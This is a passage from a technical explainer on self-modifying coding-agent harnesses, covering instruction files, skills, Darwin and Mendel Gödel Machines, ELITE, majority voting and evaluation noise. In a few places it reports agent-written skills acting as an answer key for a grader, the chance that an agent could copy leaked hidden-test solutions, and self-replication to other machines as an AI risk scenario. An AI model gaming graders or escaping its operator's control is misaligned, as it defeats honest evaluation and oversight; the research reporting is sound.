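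Compared with having no file, files written by models lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. The models' files also raised costs by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks.

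The instruction files changed what the agents did. The agents used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Most of the model-written files described the repository's layout, but this didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner. One model searched for the instruction file and reread it when its contents were already in the context.

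These results come from Python projects and measure only how many tasks were solved, so they don't rule out other benefits, such as code that follows a team's conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also cites a study that found AGENTS.md files made Codex agents more efficient.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills from human experts on 87 tasks in eight fields, including software engineering and finance. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness.

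For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it. In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Experts' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
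| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The records of a small sample of runs suggest that the results may reflect more than the quality of the skills the agents wrote. In 10 of 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a working environment, and in one case writing the skills used up the run before the agent had produced a solution.

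Some skills contained confident mistakes. One stated that a 3D file was in millimetres, and the agent that used it reported a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. This case is disputable, because the benchmark's grader was later changed to also accept the millimetre reading. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact elements the grader would check, which made it an answer key for a single task.

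*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that an earlier version of SkillsBench found a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written skills. The size of the effect evidently depends on the models and the setup, but the experiment does show that having an agent write skills beforehand can, on balance, worsen its performance.

### Writing a good edit and making use of it

An edit may fail to help because its text is poor or because the task agent doesn't use it well. Lin and colleagues tried to separate these causes by pairing seven models as improvers with six as task agents on SWE-bench Verified, SkillsBench and MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. The agent attempted a batch of tasks, the improver revised the harness based on the results, and the agent went on to the next batch. Each task's score came from an attempt made before the improver had seen the agent's work on that task.

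Lin and colleagues compared improvers by averaging the gains each produced in the same three task agents. The best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Gloaguen and colleagues had similarly found that instruction files from stronger models raised weaker agents' scores by 2 points on one set of tasks and lowered them by 3 on the other.

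The task agent mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3 points. The weaker Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained only 4.4 points, and the much stronger Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained 2.6. Each gain is the best achieved with any of three improvers, so a typical pairing would gain somewhat less.

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-level models benefit most, because strong models already solve many of the tasks and weak ones often fail to use what they are given. The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points and the stronger Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1.

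Records from SkillsBench help explain the weak models' trouble. Qwen3-32B opened a skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6, and often stopped following the skill after opening it. A judge model rated how closely each agent followed the skill, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after opening the skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. A loop might therefore discard a good edit because its task agent didn't carry it out.

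### What could explain the different results

The favorable and unfavorable studies differ in how the edits were made. Self-Harness made each edit in response to an actual failure and kept it only if the scores didn't drop. In the unfavorable studies, the instruction files and self-written skills were guesses about what would be useful, and nobody checked them before use.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) offers some further support for this explanation. It lists HarnessFix, a system that repairs a harness using records of its runs, and that raised a score on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 45.3% to 57.3%. The experts' skills in SkillsBench don't clearly contradict the explanation, even though people wrote them in advance, because the skills had in effect passed a test before the experiment began. Reviewers ran agents with and without them and rejected tasks where they made no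 measurable difference. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore probably overstates what an ordinary skill would bring.

None of these studies establishes the explanation, because too much else differs between them. Self-Harness began with a bare harness that had obvious gaps, while Gloaguen and colleagues added a file to finished commercial products, which already include many useful instructions and tools. The room for improvement matters a great deal. In *HarnessX* (2026), automatic edits improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for an agent near the top of the scale to 44 for the weakest. The kind of edit differs too. Self-Harness could change control code, which takes effect even if the model would have ignored the same advice in a file.

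It is also unclear whether learning from failures or testing the edits contributes more to the gains. In Lin and colleagues' procedure, the improver learns from earlier runs but its edits take effect without an acceptance test, and the agents still improved on average. But even an improver that guessed at random would sometimes produce a useful edit, and a good test would keep it.

An experiment could settle this by starting several copies of one agent with the same harness. Half the improvers would see records of failures, and the other half would see only the project's files. Within each half, some would adopt every edit and others only those that passed a test. All the resulting agents would then attempt new tasks.

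*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that partly addresses this question. Each model starts with a minimal working harness and has to create a better one, then improve the one it created. The study put six models through these two stages and measured the results on 2,207 tasks in four fields. The design separates skill at building a harness from skill at revising one, which a single score for the finished agent can't do. Separating the effects of evidence and testing would require varying them within the second stage.

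### How instructions pile up

If an agent adds a rule to its instructions after each failure, the instructions gradually get longer. Every rule takes up room in the context window, and the model has to work out whether it applies and what to do if it conflicts with another. The number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of rules, from 45 pairs with ten rules to 780 with forty.

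Acceptance tests can make the problem worse by keeping useless rules indefinitely. If the improver in Self-Harness proposes deleting a rule that no longer matters and the scores stay the same, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both zero, and the system rejects the deletion because it brought no gain. The instructions for autoresearch avoid this by counting a deletion as an improvement if performance does not drop.

It is less certain how much harm the extra rules do. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect from the length of an instruction file. But the developers' files in their study averaged 641 words, and a loop that runs for months could produce a much longer file. At the length studied, the problem was mainly that agents took extra steps to follow the files' instructions. GPT-5.2 also used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench tasks when it had an instruction file written by a model.

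In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The tasks with the longest skills gained almost nothing, but there were only five of them. These comparisons are between different tasks, and people may have written more documentation for the harder or messier ones. *SkillJuror* (2026) mentions that an agent with a large collection of skills may also pick the wrong one.

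*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests the problem more directly. It keeps a task the same while the harness around it grows through three to six stages. The agent always receives everything added so far, so a tool that once helped can become a distraction. The benchmark includes 520 tools and 62 specialist agents across all its versions.

The project page for *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to find "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens". A loop could work toward this by removing one rule at a time, rerunning old tasks and leaving the rule out if the scores don't fall. The system on that page stores each edit as a separate Git commit, which makes removal easy. But the testing is expensive, since a single pass through forty rules would take 5,120 runs if each removal were tested on 64 tasks, with two attempts at each.

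## What the parallel copies are for

Testing every edit on dozens of tasks takes many runs, and a loop can do them at the same time by starting several copies of the agent. Copies have other uses, and each use requires a different way of handling the results. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer starts five copies of a coding agent to fix the bug.

If all five copies have the same configuration, the developer can measure its reliability by counting how many succeed. The developer can also combine the copies' answers, or choose among them, to get one good answer. If each copy has different instructions, the developer can start later runs from the more successful variants, or merge useful changes from several variants into one new configuration.

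The copies in a self-modifying loop are ordinary processes that a controlling program starts and stops. Usually the program duplicates only the harness, and every copy sends its requests to the same model. Ren and colleagues, for example, ran all of their copies on a single server, each in its own container, an isolated environment that the program deleted after the attempt. None of the uses described above requires an agent to copy itself to other machines. Discussions of AI risk often consider that possibility, in which an agent gains access to another computer, installs itself there and keeps running outside its operator's control.

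### Measuring how reliable a configuration is

Because a model's answers vary between runs, a single run is weak evidence about a configuration. If four of five identical copies fix a bug, the best estimate of the configuration's success rate is 80%. But a configuration that succeeds only half the time would still get at least four successes out of five about 19% of the time.

An average can also hide an important difference. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), a study of repeated answers from language models, describes a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

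pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two configurations can both solve 50% of a set of tasks, one by always solving the same half and the other by solving each task half the time. With five copies, the consistent configuration still solves 50%, while the erratic one produces at least one correct solution on about 97% of the tasks.

The two configurations need different fixes. More copies won't help the consistent one, because its failures come from something missing in the harness or from the limits of the model. The erratic one could nearly double its score without any edits, given a good way to pick out the correct solutions. An improver that sees only one failed run can't tell these cases apart, and might write a new rule in response to a failure that happened by chance.

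### Combining answers by majority vote

When the answers are short and easy to compare, such as a number or a letter, a program can simply take the most common one. Researchers call this self-consistency. How much it should help is an old question in the theory of voting. For an odd number M of independent voters, each with probability p of choosing the right one of two options, the probability that the majority is right is

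P(majority right) = Σ C(M, k) p^k (1 − p)^(M−k), summed from k = (M + 1)/2 to M

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. Five copies reach the right answer if three, four or all five of them are right. With a success rate of 0.70, that gives

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

With a success rate of 0.40, the same sum is about 0.32. Voting therefore raises the success rate when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The first case is known as the Condorcet jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

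*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions, including equally competent voters, independent votes and exactly two options. The limit to two options matters less in practice, because a right answer with 40% of the votes still wins if three wrong answers get 20% each. The independence assumption is a more serious problem, because copies of one model have the same weights and usually the same instructions, so whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

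Parallel copies sometimes give nearly identical answers. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested language models that voted on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups the models represented worst.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth:

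n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where n is the number of voters, γ (gamma) is the correlation between any two of them, and n_eff is the number of independent voters whose combined vote would vary as much. At a correlation of 0.1, five copies are worth 3.6 independent voters and a thousand copies only about ten. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. As its title indicates, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models amounted to about two independent voters.

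The formula describes how much the vote varies, not whether the majority is right. If the shared influences never push the copies' chance of being right below even odds, a larger vote still converges on the truth, but more slowly. Voting fails on questions that most copies get wrong, and an average success rate hides these questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) put a model's average success rate into the voting formula for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In three of four tests, the formula predicted a wrong consensus in at most 0.6% of cases. The observed share across the tests was 42% to 60%.

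Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on each of 198 GPQA questions, using 64 answers per question. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest. Both models are small and did not use extended reasoning, so the proportions may be quite different for the models in current coding agents.

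In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which left fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

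Copies can become more independent if they receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at city council meetings with three methods that gave the same model different examples and context. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to that method. A majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method.

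### Why code usually needs a test or a judge

Five copies that fix the double-charging bug may write five different patches (sets of changes to the code). One might add a check before payment, and another might disable the button after the first click. Both could be correct, but their text has little in common, so a program can't choose a patch by counting how many match. It could group patches by how they behave, but it would need tests to do that, and it could use those tests to choose a patch without grouping them.

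Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, separate two conditions for success. At least one copy must produce a correct patch (coverage), and something must be able to recognize it (identifiability). More copies improve coverage but don't make a correct patch easier to recognize.

They tested this on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight runs, at least one patch was correct on 79.0% of them. An agent at work doesn't have the hidden tests that could identify a correct patch, so critic models rejected patches that looked wrong and a comparator model judged the rest in pairs. The chosen patch was correct on 76.4% of the tasks, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single run.

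Voting is better suited to this method because "Which of these two patches is better?" has only two answers. The comparator can answer it several times, and the program can take the majority. By the jury theorem, even a slight tendency to prefer the correct patch becomes useful with enough repetition, provided the judgments are reasonably independent. A comparator that tended to prefer the wrong patch would make the result worse than picking one at random. Giving the comparator more information about the repository can help. In one experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, this raised its advantage over guessing from 4 to 9 percentage points and the share of the gain it recovered from 24% to 40%.

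An agent can also write its own tests, but these aren't always the best way to choose a patch, because they can be based on the same misunderstanding that produced a bad one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. In one set of results, choosing by agent-written tests solved 33.6% of the tasks, while scoring patches against a list of repository-specific criteria solved 40.6%.

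Choosing a patch this way doesn't change the agent's configuration, whereas a contest between variants can.

### Variants that compete: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Zhang and colleagues kept every variant that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Keeping only the best variant would have been the simplest approach, but a change that lowers the score now can make a better change possible later. The stored variants form an archive, and any of them can become a parent unless it already has a perfect score.

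The experiment began with one agent and ran for 80 iterations, each of which produced one new variant. On SWE-bench Verified, an iteration went as follows:

1. The controlling program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a task it failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
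4. The new variant attempts 10 tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the program discards it.
5. A working variant attempts 50 more tasks and enters the archive. If it has solved over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.

The staged tests save money by reserving the longest evaluation for the most promising variants. Only 51.3% of the new variants could still edit code.

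To pick a parent, the program gives every variant in the archive a weight:

weight = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

The variant's score, α, is the share of tasks it solved, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The function s rises steeply around a score of one half, so better variants get more weight. Dividing by 1 + n reduces the weight of variants that have already produced many such children. Suppose variant A solves 50% of its tasks and has four children that can edit code, B solves 40% and has none, and C solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the program would choose A about 24% of the time, B 65% and C 11%.

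The diagnosis in step 2 used more information than an agent would normally have, since o1 also saw the hidden tests for the failed task and their results. The agent could have copied solutions into its own code, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best variant's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best variant scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search. That score overstated its performance, as one would expect when a search picks its winner by scores on those same tasks.

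Many of the changes were ordinary software improvements. The original agent could only view or replace a whole file, but later variants could view selected lines and replace a particular string. Competition between variants also produced a procedure in which the agent makes several attempts at a task and another model chooses the best.

Zhang and colleagues then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which mattered. The scores below come from the tasks used during the search, on which the original agent had scored 20.0% and 14.0%.

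| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working variant can be a parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best-scoring variant is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit became the starting point for everything after it. Always starting from the best variant avoids that problem and accounts for more than half of the archive's benefit on SWE-bench Verified. The rest came from also building on weaker variants. Two of the final agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

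When the original agent made every edit, progress soon slowed. This suggests that variants which were better at coding were also better at editing agents, but the evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it scored a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeated runs for the ablations. The full system also used more computing, costing about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench Verified, compared with $10,000 when the original agent made every edit.

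The improvements carried over to some other models and benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent, and with o3-mini it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed there. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised the SWE-bench Verified score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, and when Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with either version of Claude, it scored only about one point higher than the original agent on Polyglot. Some edits, such as a better file editor, help almost any model, but others may mainly correct problems specific to one model.

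### Learning from another lineage

DGM dates from 2025 and uses models that are now old. Later systems kept the archive but changed how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), for example, evaluates a variant by the results of its descendants. In both systems, each edit still responds to one agent's failure on one task, even though the archive records many agents attempting many tasks.

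*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) added two kinds of edit that use these records. The improver can compare the same agent's runs on two tasks and look for a shared weakness. It can also compare two agents from different lines of descent on the same task. If only one succeeded, the other studies the record of that success and adapts what worked to its own code. The system doesn't paste code from one agent into another, because the two may have developed incompatible tools.

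The advantage of a comparison is that it narrows down the possible causes of a failure. In a simplified model of the search, Liu and colleagues write the chance that an edit fixes a real fault as

chance of a fix = s × (share of suspected parts that are actually faulty)

where s is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the improver has chosen it. Suppose a failed task depends on six parts of the harness and only one is faulty. An improver that picks one of the six at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it. If another task failed because of the same fault, and the two tasks have only two parts in common, the chance rises to one in two. The reasoning depends on the failures really having the same cause, which an improver must judge from the logs.

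Agents from different lineages can be compared only if they have attempted the same task. When the system chooses an agent's next task, it therefore gives extra weight to tasks that at least one agent has failed. This increases the overlap between the tasks different agents attempt without requiring more runs.

Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel Gödel Machine with HGM, giving both the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model, the same original agent and 200 task runs. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%, a difference of only three tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%.

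The Polyglot score fell to 74.6% without comparisons between lineages and to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. The version without lineage comparisons scored lower than HGM, even though it still had one of the new kinds of edit, the one based on comparing tasks. Either comparing tasks is useless or harmful by itself, or scores vary by several points from one search to the next. Liu and colleagues say that the expense limited how many searches they could run.

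The agent developed on Polyglot also improved on other benchmarks, which is some evidence that the new edits are useful beyond Polyglot. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, it scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the original agent and 13.3% for HGM's. On a benchmark with more programming languages, it scored 55.0%, compared with 41.7% for the original agent and 43.3% for HGM's.

### Merging several edits into one agent

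The Mendel Gödel Machine passes ideas between agents but still changes one agent at a time. A loop can also make several edits separately and merge them. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues published ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a method whose loop does not use task scores.

In each round, the model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven focused improvements. Seven copies of the agent, all starting from the same parent, each implement one. Simple programs then check whether the resulting code compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.

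The agent next reads a summary of every variant that passed. It initially selects one to three whose changes seem useful and compatible, and reads their code in full. Then it rewrites the chosen improvements as one design, starting from the unchanged parent. This differs from an ordinary Git merge, which combines lines of text and can produce a program whose parts don't work together. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, including short trial runs of its main functions, it becomes the parent for the next round. Otherwise the old parent stays.

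One round shows why rewriting can be better than choosing a winner. The parent's tool for running commands didn't report whether a command had failed, and it timed out when the output was very long. One variant fixed only the first fault, and another fixed only the second. The merged tool fixed both, and in a test it returned 100,000 lines along with the correct error code.

Merging can also repair a partly sound idea. In another experiment, a variant let the agent replace text that nearly matched its request. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, it replaced `timeout_ms`, a different setting. The merged version still allowed inexact matches, but only when the text differed solely in spaces at the ends of lines, which prevented this error.

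Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and then on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. All three methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and started from the same agent. The scores are averages over three searches.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
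| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM had an advantage on those 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks because they had used the results on them throughout their searches. ELITE almost matched them without using any task results, and did better on the two benchmarks that none of the methods had used. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was somewhat further behind on SWE-bench Pro but again did best on the other two benchmarks.

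Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues kept the seven variants but replaced merging with a contest on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks, in which the highest-scoring variant became the next parent. This version reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, more than any method in the table, but only 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. They ran it only once, and on SWE-bench Verified it trailed ELITE by less than two tasks.

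ELITE still depends on basic checks that the code works. Without them, its average scores fell to 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot. After ten rounds of edits, the agent was no better than the original on one benchmark and much worse on the other two. Variants can fail badly. In the first successful round of one search, six of the seven variants scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the seventh scored 3.3%. The merged agent scored 81.7%, close to the best variant, although the loop had no access to any of these scores.

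Most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro didn't require parallel copies, since the agent still reached 81.7% with a single variant per round and no merging. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the single-variant version stayed at 64.0%, no better than the original. Going from three variants to seven raised the average over the three benchmarks from 70.5% to 76.1%, but nine did no better, at 75.6%.

### What the copies cost

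Most of the cost of competition comes from testing the variants. Testing M variants on N tasks takes M × N runs, so the contest between seven variants on 30 tasks needed 210 runs per round. In DGM's original experiment, one evaluation on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 variants could still edit code, and evaluating them at that price would account for roughly $14,000 of the $22,000 total.

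Both models and searches have since become much cheaper. Ren and colleagues report these figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Method | Task runs during the search | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 810 | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 800 | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 hours | $8 |

ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as DGM and 3.2 times as fast as HGM. These ratios depend partly on the settings, because DGM made one edit at a time while ELITE worked on seven. The fall in DGM's cost from $22,000 to $45 overstates the progress, because the newer search was shorter and used a cheaper model. Searches can still be slow. The Mendel Gödel Machine took 96 hours on SWE-bench Verified with eight Nvidia H100 processors, even though it used only 200 task runs.

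The finished agent may also cost more to use. Zhang and colleagues found that DGM's better variants tended to be more expensive to run, although some expensive variants did worse than cheaper ones. An agent that makes several attempts at every task uses more computing each time, so part of its higher score comes from the extra computing rather than better use of the same amount. Under ELITE's instructions, the agent should not stack several complete passes through a task.

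A similar trade-off applies to voting. In Bahuguna's experiment, voting among 64 answers per question, instead of using a single answer, raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Voting requires generating the extra answers again for every new question, whereas a better harness has to be found only once.

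## Telling a better version from a lucky one

A loop that tests many variants usually keeps the one with the highest score. That variant may be better than the others, or it may have been lucky. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on the Polyglot coding benchmark scored lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks that guided the search.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most probable token, two runs of the same agent differ in practice. Small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied.

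*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 that matched for the first 93 tokens. The task was to change how Django, a Python web framework, loops over the pages of a long list. At the 94th token, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, studied more of the code and solved the task. Agents are especially sensitive to such small differences because the output of each command becomes part of the text that determines the next command.

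Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows where such variation comes from. One agent attempted each of the benchmark's 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

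Scores also depend on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the most and least generous allowances of machine resources. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0. In a loop, copies that share one computer can slow each other down, and a good edit may lose because it was tested while the computer was busy.

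### The error in a score

If an agent has probability p of solving a task and attempts n tasks once each, the standard error of its success rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For an agent that truly solves half of all tasks, tested on 50 of them, it is √(0.25 / 50) = 0.071, or 7.1 points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this agent will usually score between 36% and 64%. With 500 tasks, ten times as many, the standard error falls only by a factor of about three, to 2.2 points.

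The formula accounts for chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcome of each attempt. When an agent repeats the same tasks, only the outcomes vary, which is why the scores in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment varied somewhat less from run to run than the formula gives for 500 tasks.

### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose a loop creates 20 variants and none of the edits makes any difference, so every variant truly solves 50% of tasks. The loop tests each one on 50 tasks. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about

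50 + 1.87 × 7.1 ≈ 63%

With 500 tasks per variant, the same calculation gives about 54%. In both cases the winner is no better than the variants it beat, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

| Equal variants tested | Winner's average score, 50 tasks each | Winner's average score, 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

Adding variants makes the best score more misleading unless each variant also gets more tasks. To go from 20 variants to 100 and keep the overstatement at 13 points, the loop would need about 90 tasks per variant instead of 50, raising the total from 1,000 runs to 9,000. If the original 1,000 runs were spread over 100 variants, each would get only ten tasks, and the best would score about 88%.

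This calculation is somewhat pessimistic. Variants usually attempt the same tasks, and an agent always solves some of them and never solves others. If half of the 50 tasks always turn out the same way and the rest are coin flips, the best of 20 equally good variants scores about 59%. In a real search, some variants are also better than others, and the winner is more likely than the rest to be one of the better ones. Choosing the variant with the highest score can still be sensible, but that score is a poor estimate of how good the variant is.

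### How a loop can get worse while its scores rise

Mistaken choices can add up over many rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyzes a loop in which every proposed edit is equally harmful and each round uses new tasks. If the loop adopts the top-scoring edit whenever it scores higher than the current version, true performance drifts downward, even though every accepted edit scored as an improvement.

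For example, suppose each edit lowers the true success rate by one point, and the old and new versions' scores each have an independent error of 7.1 points. With one proposal per round, the harmful edit looks like an improvement in about 46% of rounds, so ten rounds lower the true rate by 4.6 points on average. With 20 proposals per round, at least one looks like an improvement in about 94% of rounds, and the average loss doubles to more than 9 points, even though the log would show nine or ten improvements.

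*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment, in which a loop edited the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models as they answered school mathematics and science questions. The loop scored every edit on the same small set of questions, and ZayxShawn used a separate set to check whether the accepted edits helped. Even when no real gain was available, the loop accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of them didn't help on the separate questions, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points.

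Reusing the same tasks can instead block new edits. A version that was lucky on those tasks sets a high score for its successors to beat, which may keep out good edits as well as bad ones. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, they had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The final score on the selection tasks exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They did not find the decline that ZayxShawn reported. The evidence for inflated scores is therefore strong, but whether performance actually deteriorates seems to depend on the setup.

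ZayxShawn proposes a stricter rule for accepting edits. The loop runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignores tasks on which both get the same result. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the new version succeeds, and multiplies it by 0.5 each time only the old version succeeds. It adopts the edit once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit applies to each edit separately, so a loop that tried 100 useless edits might still accept about five. *SAGE* (2026) describes another paired test, for edits to an agent's skills.

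Strict rules also reject some small improvements that are real. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, the ordinary rule produced a gain of 18 points and the strict one a gain of 14. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules over whole runs, and none reliably produced a better final agent than keeping whichever version scored higher.

### Real gains that don't carry over

An edit can also overfit, meaning that it reliably helps on the tasks used for selection but not on others. Suppose three of a loop's 50 tasks involve a database that hangs, and an edit adds an instruction to restart it. The edit reliably adds 6 points on those 50 tasks but doesn't help on projects without that database. Rerunning the same tasks would shrink a lucky edit's lead but not this one's, so detecting overfitting requires different tasks.

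It is harder to say how different the test data needs to be from the data the agents used. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, checking their changes on flights from 2006. The improved programs ranked almost exactly the same on a million other 2006 flights that the agents never saw, so luck did not explain the ranking. On flights from 2007, however, the programs kept only a third of their gain, a loss that the test on unseen 2006 flights had not revealed.

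### RRSI and its limits on the search

In statistics, regularization means restricting a model to keep it from fitting random noise in its data. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a self-modifying loop. Its method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, lets the improver edit any part of the harness but limits how it searches and what it may keep.

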